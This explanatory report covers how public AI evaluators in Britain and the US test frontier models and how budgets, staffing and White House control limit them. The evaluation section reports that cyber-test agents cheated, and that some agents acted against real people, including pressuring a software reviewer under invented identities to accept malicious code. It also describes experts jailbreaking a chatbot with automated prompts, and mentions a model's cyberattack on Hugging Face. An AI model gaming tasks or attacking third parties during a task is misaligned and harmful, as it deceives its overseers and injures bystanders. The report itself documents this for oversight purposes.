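# Whether public AI evaluators can keep pace on fluctuating budgets and staffing

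## What public AI evaluators do and what a test requires

A public AI evaluator is a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards. Dangerous abilities include breaking into computer networks, helping someone build a chemical or biological weapon, and carrying out long tasks without human direction. Safeguards are the training and filters meant to keep people from misusing these abilities. Frontier models, the most capable at any given time, come from a handful of companies known as labs, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

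Labs test their own models too, but governments have added testers partly because a company has an interest in the result. "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," the former British prime minister Rishi Sunak told The New York Times, in an article that also ran in The Star as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Governments also have intelligence about attackers and weapons that companies lack, according to *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in October 2024.

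Most public AI evaluators are not regulators. The British one has no legal power to make a lab hand over a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*), and the American one works through voluntary agreements. The main exception is the European AI Office, which can draw on EU law. A good test result is also not official approval. In 2024, the British evaluator considered the science too immature to certify any system as safe.

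### Origins

In 2023 Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. By Sunak's account in The Star, they said that AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace that surprised even them. Britain already had a small Frontier AI Taskforce. That November, at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park, Sunak announced its successor, the AI Safety Institute, which is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It was renamed the AI Security Institute (the UK institute, for short) on February 14, 2025.

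The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute at the same summit, according to the EA Crux Project's wiki entry *US AI Safety Institute*. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a change that Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) linked to a greater emphasis on AI's commercial potential. Since autumn 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is the administration's current term for AI. The center has remained part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, throughout these changes.

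Other governments followed, and a network formed in 2024 links institutes in Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. It too has dropped "safety" from its name, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### One evaluation from start to finish

Pre-deployment testing, which means testing a model before its developer releases it, requires the lab's consent and more than ordinary customer access. The AI Security Institute asks for the version the lab intends to release and a "helpful only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. It also asks to switch filters on and off, to fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples), and to talk with the lab's own testers, who know how to get the best out of the model. Finally,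 it asks the lab to promise not to log the test questions. Each of these requests takes up the time of busy lab staff, and the lab can refuse any of them.

Access can also fail for reasons that neither the evaluator nor the developer controls and that a bigger budget would not fix. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the UK institute would not get the two companies' new models. According to a Telegraph story summarized in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share them before release, but had dropped the request by October 11.

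Testers need to prepare tasks long before a model arrives. They start by working out a route to harm, including who might misuse the model, what that person already knows, and which step is hard enough that help would matter. If the concern is an inexperienced attacker, the prompts should sound like a novice's, and testers sometimes take them from recordings of real novices. Some tasks are sets of questions, and another language model grades the answers using marking schemes written by specialists. In other tasks, the model acts as an agent, a program that takes many steps using software tools. In a "capture the flag" exercise, the agent must find a string of text that the testers have hidden in a computer system. A cyber range is larger, a simulated network in which the agent must chain many such steps together.

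This work requires specialist knowledge and staff time. In 2024 the AI Security Institute estimated that building its test suites took thousands of hours. People who handle the most sensitive material may also need security clearance, and the highest British level usually requires ten or more years of recent residence in the country, according to the institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. The time between getting access to a model and its release can be short, so the institute designs its experiments and drafts the form of its report before it gets access.

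How much of the toolkit the testers then use depends on what they find. The institute's 2024 scheme had three tiers, which it described as an ideal rather than settled practice:

| Tier | Work involved | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many risk areas | A few days to run; one to two weeks with checks and reporting |
| Standard | Manual tuning, new attack methods, some probing by experts | One to two weeks |
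| Elevated | Full expert probing, sometimes a study with human participants | Several weeks |

Automated tests are inexpensive and broad, and NIST considers them particularly useful to organizations short of time or expertise, but they resemble real use the least. Studies with human participants come closest to measuring what matters, because they compare how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as internet search. These studies take so long that no evaluator can run them for every risk. The method is also still unsettled, and NIST is taking public comments on its draft guidance for such studies until February 22, 2027.

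Once testers have access to a model, they begin elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. The same model can look weak or strong depending on how people use it. Testers rewrite prompts, adjust settings, fine-tune, and build "scaffolding", software that gives the model tools and feeds its own results back to it. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* warns that too little elicitation leads testers to underestimate a model. Testers can also overestimate a model if they tune their methods on the tasks they later score, so the institute uses separate tasks for tuning and measurement. Elicitation mainly requires skilled labor, and nobody knows how to tell when it is finished. The institute conceded in 2024 that it was a long way from showing what a determined attacker could extract from a model.

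Tests also require repeated runs, because a model's output varies from one try to the next. Running 50 tasks 10 times each takes 500 trials. Rare successes are easy to miss. If a model has a 1 percent chance of completing an attack on any one try, the chance of seeing no success in *n* independent tries is 0.99 to the power *n*, which is about 90 percent for 10 tries and about 37 percent for 100. A tester with a small budget would often record that the model cannot do something it can do, while an attacker can keep trying.

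Every trial uses inference compute, the computing power needed to run a trained model. Testers usually cap it with a token budget, a limit on how much text the model may read and write in one attempt (a token is a word or part of one). Some frontier evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens, according to *Optimal stopping*, a 2026 post from the AI Security Institute. The post introduced software that reduces compute use by tracking the uncertainty around each score and stopping the repetitions once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. The software requires more data when the success rate appears to be below 1 percent. In tests on public benchmarks, it cut the number of planned runs by 57 to 97 percent without changing the scores. Those benchmarks included mathematics and science questions, which are far shorter than an attack on a simulated network, and the institute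 expects smaller reductions where the original plan already called for few runs.

Scores alone can mislead, so staff also read the transcripts, the full record of what the model wrote and did. The AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, according to a July 2026 entry in its *Updates on AISI's work*. A run that counts as a success may therefore have reached the answer in a way the designers never intended.

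One evaluation from that month shows how much can go unnoticed in test records, and why the work needs secure facilities. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes how staff ran seven models a total of 122 times on two cyber ranges, with the labs' hacking filters off and internet access on, to measure the models' full capabilities. In 10 of the runs, agents acted against real people and organizations. The worst case was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project, using invented identities to pressure its reviewer. Security staff noticed odd outgoing traffic on July 28 and stopped everything within about an hour. Over the following days, staff reviewed every run by automated scan and by hand. They also found that faulty instructions had led some agents to infer that the task had no permitted solution.

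The institute found no real-world harm from the episode, but it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations while it tightened internet controls, built live monitoring and revised its test designs. Most work could not resume until around October 1, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

Evaluators test safeguards separately, with the filters on. The New York Times article in The Star describes four of the institute's experts asking a chatbot for help with a biological weapon. When it refused, they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it complied. On another occasion, the team needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The team passes its findings to the company, which attempts a fix and reports back. Attack specialists and compute are the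 main expenses, but the exercise is much less useful if the lab does not act on the findings.

The findings go to the lab, ideally before release, and to the parts of government that deal with security. The public may see some of them. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry ministry (ISED) urges evaluators to disclose enough for readers to understand and trust a result. But details of a successful attack could help criminals, and a lab that knew the tasks could prepare its model for them. techUK (2024), a British trade association, reported early on that the UK institute would keep its methods confidential and publish only selected results.

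Politics can further limit what evaluators publish. In June 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described an instruction to the US center to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. The center has since posted an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released that month, so any halt did not cover every model.

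### How public money reaches an evaluator

The US center depends on money that Congress approves each year. NIST sends its budget request to the Commerce Department, which sends a request to the White House budget office, and the president then submits one for the whole government to Congress. Congress does not have to follow it. House and Senate committees write their own versions, the two chambers settle their differences, and the president signs the result. This law, called an appropriation, gives an agency money to spend, usually for one fiscal year, which runs from October through September. Congress funds NIST through a few large accounts, so the center's share depends on NIST's spending plan and any instructions lawmakers attach.

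NIST's budget has long lead times. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), presented in June 2026, shows work on three fiscal years overlapping. The executive branch was reviewing how NIST would spend its 2026 money, which Congress had approved only after that year began. Congress was working on the 2027 budget, and officials were starting on the request for fiscal 2028, which ends that September. Whoever drafts that request has to guess what testing will cost two years and several generations of models later.

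An authorization law sets up a program or defines its duties and may name a funding level, but it provides no money. For example, a June 2026 bill text from the House Science Committee (2026) lists duties for the center and would let the Commerce Secretary study whether it should become a separate agency. If Congress passed such a bill, the center would still need an appropriation every year.

If Congress hasn't passed an appropriation when the fiscal year starts in October, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap that keeps agencies running, mostly at the previous year's funding level and generally without new programs. For a body that needs to grow, this amounts to a funding freeze of unknown length. If Congress passes neither, much of the agency's work stops.

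British funding is planned further ahead. In a spending review, the Treasury sets each department's budget for several years, with separate totals for day-to-day and capital spending. The department divides its total among its programs, and Parliament approves the money one financial year at a time, from April to March. The UK institute can therefore hire and sign contracts with some confidence about later years, though its department can still cut its share and a new review can reopen the whole settlement. Unspent money does not automatically carry over, which is a problem for an evaluator whose computing bills rise sharply whenever a lab releases a model.

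### Four tests of keeping pace

An evaluator can keep up in one respect and fall behind in another, so it helps to judge four things separately.

A test is timely if its results arrive while people can still act on them. Before release, the lab needs them early enough to repair a safeguard or delay the launch. After release, people who defend computer networks or prepare for other attacks need them early enough to respond to the warning. The UK institute's testers could need a month or more for a model that raises concern at every tier of their scheme, and a lab doesn't have to wait that long.

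Coverage is whether testing reaches all the major labs and all the serious risks. Evaluators can test models with downloadable weights, including the leading Chinese ones, without anyone's permission, but they usually get access only when the public does. Coverage of closed models depends on the developer's consent. Evaluators can also miss risk areas because they lack the right specialists. A team of excellent hackers, for example, cannot judge advice about pathogens.

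A test has depth if the testers put in enough effort to reveal a model's real abilities. One success proves that the model can do the task, if the transcript confirms it, but a failure shows only that the model did not do it with the prompts, tools and token budget it was given. A reassuring report from an underfunded evaluator may therefore be the result of too little testing.

Freedom to report is evaluators' ability to tell the public, other governments and the labs what they found, including when the findings are unwelcome. Extra money does little to increase this freedom, because ministers or a confidentiality agreement with a lab may restrict what even a well-funded, fast and thorough evaluator can share.

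## The US center: flat appropriations and staff turnover

The US center has received about $10 million a year since fiscal 2024, while the models it tests have become far more capable and the government has asked more of it. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported in July 2026 that the fiscal 2026 amount matched the previous two years. The center also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal pool meant for upgrading agencies' computer systems.

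| Fiscal year | Money for the center | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About $10 million | Annual appropriation |
| 2025 | About $10 million | Continuing resolution for the full year |
| 2026 | Up to $10 million | Appropriation signed January 23, 2026 |
| 2025 and 2026 together | $10 million | Technology Modernization Fund loan |
| 2027 | $27 million requested | Continuing resolution until December 11, 2026 |

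If NIST split the loan evenly, the center had about $15 million in each of those two years. Going back to $10 million under the current stopgap would then be a cut of a third, even though appropriations haven't changed.

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* records a $4.3 million transfer "for IT modernization" in fiscal 2025 from the General Services Administration, the agency that houses the fund. It doesn't name the center as the recipient, and it lists no such transfer for 2026, so the timing of the rest of the loan is unclear. The loan must also be repaid. A House Science Committee list shows that in June 2026 Rep. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, offered and then withdrew an amendment on appropriations and "reimbursement of loans", which may refer to this loan.

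Even without the loan, a flat budget buys a little less each year. NIST expected rising pay, benefits, overheads and prices to add about $0.9 million, or 1.7 percent, to the cost of its existing AI work in fiscal 2027.

### Why published figures differ

Reports on the fiscal 2026 budget mention both $55 million and $10 million. The $10 million is part of the $55 million. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the explanatory statement, in which lawmakers tell agencies how to use the money in a bill. The statement sets aside "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research and measurement, including "up to $10,000,000" to expand that work through the center.

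The wording also protects NIST's AI work as a whole better than it protects the center. NIST must spend at least $55 million on AI, but the center's $10 million is a maximum, with no guaranteed minimum. Most of the rest pays for broader work on guidelines, benchmarks and standards.

The fiscal 2027 request for the center has been reported as both $27 million and $28 million. NIST's submission adds $16.053 million to an existing base of $11 million, for a total of about $27 million. The June 2026 slides by Gates and Szakal show the center going from $11.0 million to $28.0 million. In the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a July hearing, NIST's entire AI budget rises by $17.0 million, from $56.0 million to $73.0 million, but $0.947 million of that is the adjustment for the rising cost of existing work. The slides seem to credit the center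 with all $17.0 million, so $27 million is the better figure.

The $11 million base still exceeds the $10 million ceiling, and NIST doesn't explain why. Its 2026 AI budget was $1 million above the minimum Congress set, and it may have counted that extra million toward the center. It may instead have included the cost adjustment in the base.

### What $27 million would buy

The administration sent its request to Congress in April 2026. About $11 million of the requested increase would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign systems to find out what they can do, where they are vulnerable and whether they threaten national security. Another $5 million would pay for research and publishing evaluations, "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". The named subjects include hacking, chemical and biological threats, and Chinese models.

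NIST would add 34 positions, including five AI research scientists, five AI evaluation scientists, four research engineers or scientists and two senior specialists in offensive hacking. Two others are physical scientists, but none has a biology job title. The center could borrow biologists from NIST's biotechnology program, which had the equivalent of 140 full-time staff in the 2026 budget, but the same request would cut that program's funding by 35 percent.

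Pay and benefits for the new staff would cost about $5.1 million in the first year, less than a third of the increase. That assumes the 34 positions provide only 25 full-time equivalents (FTEs, each one person's full-time work for a year), because filling jobs takes time. Research contracts and other outside services would cost another $5.7 million. NIST also budgets $1.8 million for equipment and $1.9 million for communications, utilities and miscellaneous charges. The request has no separate line for inference compute, which could fall under several of these headings, so it doesn't show how deeply the center could afford to test.

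With the increase, NIST aimed to publish eight "rapid testing and evaluation reports" on frontier models in 2027, ten in 2028 and 12 a year from 2029. Without it, NIST expected to publish four a year in 2027 and 2028 and five a year from 2029.

In 2027 an extra $16 million would buy four more published reports. The money would also pay for equipment, new test methods and unpublished work, so dividing it by four would overstate the cost of a report. But the targets are low if the aim is coverage. Four reports a year would be too few to cover one model each from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and a single Chinese developer. Eight would be enough, with three left over for second models or for retesting models after updates.

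### Fiscal 2027 without a full budget

The center's requested increase is rare in a budget that would cut NIST's funding from $1.85 billion to $854 million. Much of that cut would come from ending one-time projects that lawmakers added and closing a program for small manufacturers, but NIST's laboratories would also lose money. Funding for quantum research would fall by $29.5 million from its adjusted 2026 level, and funding for basic measurement science by $52.9 million.

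Congress has been more generous to NIST overall, though not necessarily to its laboratories, which share an account with the center. The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill on May 13 by 32 votes to 28, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). The bill would provide $725.4 million for laboratory programs, slightly less than the president requested. The committee's Democrats put the cut from the 2026 level at $119 million. If the bill's amount became final, NIST could give the center its full increase only by cutting its other laboratory work further.

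The Senate moved much later. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), is dated November 12, six weeks into the fiscal year it would fund. A summary by the committee's Republicans, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and names AI among the fields the money should support. It has no figure for the center, whose share may again depend on an explanatory statement.

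The center is running on a continuing resolution that expires on December 11. *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, an analysis by the advocacy group Stand Up for Science Foundation, described negotiations between the two chambers as still under way on November 19. The resolution covers 72 days, about a fifth of the year, which would give the center about $2 million at the 2026 rate.

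Uncertainty about funding hurts hiring as much as the amount does. A permanent employee needs a salary for years, but a manager who fills one of the 34 proposed jobs in November can't be sure the money for it will exist in January. If Congress then settles on $10 million, the salary has to be taken from other spending. It is safer to delay hiring until the budget is settled, but a candidate with an offer from a lab may accept it in the meantime.

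Stopgap funding also complicates contracts. An evaluator can usually get better terms on computing or specialist services by committing for a year, but under a stopgap it may be able to commit to only a few weeks or months at a time. It also can't easily set money aside for a burst of testing if it doesn't know whether a major model will come out before or after its budget is approved.

The center's year now normally begins without a regular appropriation. Congress never passed a regular Commerce, Justice, Science bill for fiscal 2025, and a stopgap covered the full year. The fiscal 2026 law followed a record-long government shutdown. President Trump signed it on January 23, 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year, according to fedbudgetguy's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*. Agencies then had 45 days to submit spending plans. A job that NIST first advertised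 after that could easily have stayed empty until summer.

The center's capacity to test models depends on its ability to hire as well as on its appropriation. In fiscal 2025 NIST had $51.0 million for all its AI work but committed only $38.2 million of it to salaries, contracts and other expenses. It planned to commit $70.0 million in 2026, $14.0 million more than that year's appropriation, which would require money left over from earlier years. NIST doesn't say how much of this money belonged to the center. Still, a program that leaves a quarter of its money unused in one year would not necessarily test more models the next year if Congress only increased its funding.

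### Bills that name a larger amount

Members of Congress have proposed larger amounts in authorization bills, which do not themselves provide money. The main one, H.R. 9363 by Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would write the center into law, rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and assign it to evaluate AI-related risks to national and economic security. The House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation* says the bill would also strengthen voluntary cooperation with industry, so it would not give the center power to demand a model from a company.

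The committee unanimously approved the bill on June 25, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032, double the current appropriation but $7 million less than the administration had requested for 2027 two months before the vote.

Obernolte called the bill's funding level "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year. He then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much the center needed. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, supported an increase but wanted to avoid a number that might hurt the bill's chances later. Lofgren said she would have voted for the amendment. Obernolte also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire, again because the right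 number was unclear. With the cap in place, the center could be unable to recruit all the specialists it wanted even if its budget were much larger.

On June 2, Obernolte and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had already released a broader discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which reportedly also sets the center's funding at $100 million a year. That draft ties the funding to a much more contentious proposal to override many state AI laws, which H.R. 9363 does not include.

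On July 22 Obernolte asked Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, whether the center had enough resources. Kratsios answered that it "can certainly benefit from more" and said it was hard to recruit testers who could earn far more at a company. He wanted the center to attract talented people for temporary government service, which he called "tours of duty". Obernolte repeated that the center would eventually need close to $100 million a year, not far from a published estimate of $84 million. He pointed to OpenAI's disclosure the day before that one of its models had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

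Both parties on the committee support the center, and the president's science adviser has told them that it could use more money. That money has been much harder to get than agreement on the need for it. Unlike a committee that writes an authorization, appropriators have to find savings elsewhere in NIST's budget.

### How many people the center has

NIST publishes staff numbers for its AI work as a whole but not for the center alone. The broader program had 81 positions but 67 FTEs in fiscal 2025, so a good part of its planned capacity was missing. For 2026 NIST planned on 93 positions and 82 FTEs. The requested increase would bring the total to 127 positions and 111 FTEs in 2027.

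In NIST's request, each additional full-time equivalent (FTE) costs about $203,000 in pay and benefits. At that rate, the center's entire $11 million base would cover about 54 people, with nothing left for computing, contracts or equipment. The center therefore probably has well under 54 people on its own payroll, although people on loan from elsewhere could add to its staff.

Losing a handful of people matters in a group this small. Elizabeth Kelly, the center's first director, left in February 2025, soon after the change of administration. In the following weeks NIST dismissed dozens of probationary employees, most of them fairly new to their jobs. Such cuts are risky for a young organization because many of its specialists are recent hires. The NIST account that funds the laboratories and the center went from 2,675 positions in fiscal 2025 to 2,450 in 2026, although its AI program gained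 12.

The leadership then changed repeatedly in 2026. In April the center got a new director, whom the government fired within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published on November 8. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the center has had no permanent leader since. Its acting director is Arvind Raman, a mechanical engineer from Purdue University whom the Senate confirmed on May 18 to run NIST. Raman therefore has to divide his time between the center and an agency with about 2,500 staff and a 2026 budget of $1.85 billion.

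A leadership vacancy is especially difficult for an evaluator that depends on voluntary agreements, because someone has to persuade labs to provide early access, negotiate what the center may publish and decide which model to test when two arrive at once. Career staff can do much of this work, but they are in a weaker position if a lab's executives doubt that the person they are dealing with will still be in charge next month.

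### Published tests and the halt

The center's early public reports came from joint work with the UK institute. The two published a report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and one on OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. They tested both models before release but published the reports afterward. The center published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025 and its assessment of GLM-5.2 in 2026.

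The number of published reports is a poor measure of how many models the center tested, because some results go only to labs or other parts of the government. However, NIST chose that measure when it asked Congress for more money.

That choice is hard to reconcile with the reported halt to such publications in June 2026. Two months earlier, the administration had asked for $5 million for research and published evaluations and promised eight reports in 2027. If the halt continues, the center could receive all $27 million, test more models than ever and still miss the eight-report target.

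In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. By then OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the center more money and support, which is unusual for a company whose models the center tests. A lab may have its own reasons to prefer a capable federal tester, such as avoiding a different set of tests in every state. OpenAI's support is still some evidence that the center could get more funding without industry opposition.

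In November ABC News said the center had stopped publishing its research. The GLM-5.2 assessment did appear, so the restriction may mainly cover American models, whose developers share them voluntarily and whose weaknesses the government may want to keep quiet. A report on a Chinese model with downloadable weights raises fewer such problems. This is a guess, because the administration hasn't publicly explained the policy.

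### Answering to the White House

White House involvement in running the center seems to go back to the spring. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a story from The Information, a technology news site. According to the story, about six months earlier Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had asked two White House officials, Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the center. That request would date from around April, the same month the center's new director lost the job, though Reuters did not connect the two events.

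According to the same story, the administration now planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes AI decisions. Also in October, Trump gave Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the additional job of coordinating AI policy across the government.

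In the November ABC News story, two former government officials described a looser arrangement in which staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The officials were anonymous, as were the October story's sources, and the White House did not answer ABC News' specific questions about the center. The two accounts agree on the direction of the change, but neither establishes whether anyone has formally moved or who now approves the center's findings.

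Some critics fear that political officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the AP that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts serve the public best. The AP compared the center with the federal agency that crash-tests cars, sets safety standards and publishes the data, which drivers can look up even if the carmaker would prefer they didn't.

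The center was never strongly independent. The commerce secretary and the head of NIST are both presidential appointees, and the reported publication halt came months before the news of the October move. But NIST has a long tradition of technical measurement, and having its managers between the testers and the president's advisers gives inconvenient results some protection. Kratsios is also responsible for promoting American leadership in AI. If the center reported that a leading American model was dangerous, that duty could conflict with letting the center speak freely.

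Others reasonably see an opportunity for the center to gain standing and perhaps money. A warning about a model's hacking ability is more useful if it reaches the national cyber director the same day, and a lab might find it harder to refuse a request for access backed by the White House. Tests could become timelier and cover more models, even if the public learned less about them.

The case that the reported move would bring the center more money is weaker so far. The administration made its $27 million request in April, well before the reported move, and Congress had not approved it by November 19. Kratsios also has little to share. The president's 2027 budget requests just under $8 million and 33 full-time-equivalent staff for the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which makes the office smaller than the center would be under the same budget. Kratsios can argue for the center inside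 the White House, but Congress would still have to provide the money. In the meantime, a group that may have only a few dozen employees could lose the daily attention of three of its most senior people.

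## An estimate of what the US center would need

Obernolte gave no breakdown for his figure of close to $100 million a year, but the higher figure in a detailed estimate from that spring is near it. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated what the US center would need to carry out its duties under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. It calculated that the center had about $15 million a year available, counting half of the one-time loan. It estimated that a "limited" center would need $26 million a year and an "equipped" one $84 million.

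The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants the center to grow and presents $84 million as a bargain, about the price of one F-35 fighter jet. It also campaigns more broadly to rebuild the government's own ability to get things done. According to its *Team* page, its funders include the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, Arnold Ventures and Open Philanthropy, and it takes no money from corporations or foreign governments, which rules out direct funding from labs. But Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is a major funder of groups worried about AI risk.

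The think tank based its figures on interviews with people at leading evaluation organizations and on a comparison of the US center's staffing with that of bodies such as the UK institute. The interviewees are likely to know what testing models costs, but they may also favor bigger budgets for it.

### What each version could do

A limited center would run its core tests on new American and foreign models, covering hacking, weapons of mass destruction and, in Chinese models, propaganda and hidden backdoors. It would also write baseline standards and send a small team to international standards bodies. It could do little to advise intelligence agencies on what to find out about foreign AI projects, and it would have no capacity for joint research with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency.

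With adequate resources, the center could run a much fuller set of tests, and run them more often. It could also help set up a clearinghouse where banks and utilities report AI-enabled attacks, and help companies protect their technology from theft.

Much of the difference between the two is therefore coordination and intelligence work rather than testing. The two workstreams that include testing make up 74 percent of the direct staff cost. If they account for the same share of other costs, they cost about $62 million of the $84 million. That $62 million also covers writing standards and studying foreign competition. The Action Plan recommends these duties but doesn't legally require them, so an administration that mainly wanted tests could seek less money.

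The president's 2027 request of about $27 million almost matches the cost of the limited version. Officials prepared it before Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed a jump in hacking ability. The $20 million in H.R. 9363 is less than even the limited version would cost, and it wasn't based on an estimate of need. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a procedural rule keeps such bills under a ceiling set by House appropriators, which was $20 million. The House Science Committee still added duties to the bill, including assessing trends in AI systems that carry out AI research on their own.

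### Rebuilding the arithmetic

The calculation starts with one employee paid $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. The think tank multiplies this by 1.8 to cover benefits and other internal running costs, which gives $351,360. It based the multiplier on NIST's 2025 budget, where the ratio was 1.78 excluding research contracts, grants and contracted services.

Dividing each workstream's cost by $351,360 gives almost exactly whole numbers of people (10, 70, 39 and 29), so the four workstreams seem to include only staff costs, for 148 people in total. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a later report from the same think tank, gives the total headcount as 184. That leaves 36 people for leadership, operations and other support.

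| Item | Staff | Cost per year (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Bring AI expertise into government | 10 | $3.5 |
| Develop evaluations and standards | 70 | $24.6 |
| Monitor AI and run evaluations | 39 | $13.7 |
| Share findings and work with industry and other countries | 29 | $10.2 |
| Leadership, operations and support | 36 | $12.6 |
| *All staff* | *184* | *$64.7* |
| Other overhead, 10% of staff cost | | $6.5 |
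| *Base: staff plus overhead* | | *$71.1* |
| Contracts and grants, 10% of base | | $7.1 |
| Compute, 8% of base | | $5.7 |
| **Total** | **184** | **$83.9** |

The calculation 184 × $351,360 × 1.10 × 1.18 gives $83.9 million, which is consistent with the published total. The think tank describes a ratio of six to ten technical staff for each support employee, but its estimate has 148 technical staff and 36 support staff, or about four to one. A ratio of six to one would reduce the total to about $79 million. The extra posts may be leadership and briefing staff on top of ordinary support.

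Total spending in this model is about $456,000 per employee. At that rate, $26 million would support 57 people and about $1.8 million of compute, if the limited version uses the same percentages. The current $15 million would support 33 people. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts the center's staff at 20 to 30 full-time employees, so the model roughly fits the center as it is now.

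### One salary for everyone

The think tank acknowledges that its flat salary is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers. These errors partly cancel. If the 36 support staff earned $120,000 on average and 30 senior researchers earned $250,000, the total would fall by only $2.5 million.

A mistake in the average salary would change the total much more, because every other item is a percentage of pay. Each $1,000 on the average salary adds about $430,000 to the total. NIST's 2027 request allows about $203,000 for a new employee's pay and benefits, which suggests a salary nearer $150,000 if benefits add a third. At $150,000, the same 184 people would cost $64.5 million. NIST might struggle to fill the jobs at that salary, and if it had to pay more, $64.5 million would cover fewer testers than planned.

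Federal rules generally cap total pay, including bonuses, at $250,600, according to the America First Policy Institute. An average salary at that cap would raise the total to roughly $97 million. Scaling every cost with salaries would give $108 million, but that is too high because rent and equipment don't cost more when salaries rise. Even at the cap, the center would pay technical staff far less than labs do.

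The 10 percent for other overhead may also double-count some costs, because the 1.8 multiplier already covers NIST's internal operations. Without the 10 percent, the total is $76 million.

### Compute as a share of payroll

The weakest assumption is that compute costs 8 percent of the base. This ties the compute budget to payroll rather than to the amount of testing. In the model, raising the average salary to $250,600 would add $1.6 million for compute even if no more tests were planned. If labs released twice as many models, the compute budget would stay the same.

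The $5.7 million gives a rough testing budget of about $475,000 per model if the center tests 12 models a year and spends none of the money on developing new tests. Running 50 tasks 100 times each would take 5,000 attempts per model, leaving about $95 per attempt. That is ample for short questions but may be too little for an agent that works through a simulated network for hours, particularly if the center wants to compare several kinds of scaffolding.

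The center already appears to spend a larger share of its budget on things other than staff than the model allows. If 25 employees cost $351,360 each, they use $8.8 million of the $15 million, leaving 41 percent for everything else, compared with 23 percent in the think tank's model. Unfilled jobs or unspent money could explain part of the gap, but the America First Policy Institute says the center has few employees for its budget because computing is expensive.

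Some tests also need secure machines, which the 8 percent would probably not cover. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* points out that some evaluations need full access to a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. The center would then have to host the model itself and protect it from foreign spies. The memo cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough, far fewer than labs use for training. The main difficulty is securing them, and the center couldn't easily borrow machines that are already secure. In 2025, US Central Command acquired 28 Nvidia H100 chips for classified work, and its chief data officer knew of no one else in the Defense Department with that much classified computing.

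The table shows how changing one or two assumptions affects the total. The headcount is 184 except in the final row, which concerns how long tests last.

| Assumption changed | Compute (millions) | Total (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5.7 | $83.9 |
| Average salary of $150,000 | $4.4 | $64.5 |
| Average salary of $250,600 | $7.3 | $107.7 |
| Compute at 20% of base | $14.2 | $92.4 |
| Compute at 50% of base | $35.6 | $113.8 |
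| Compute equal to base | $71.1 | $149.3 |
| Salary of $250,600 and compute at 50% | $45.6 | $146.1 |
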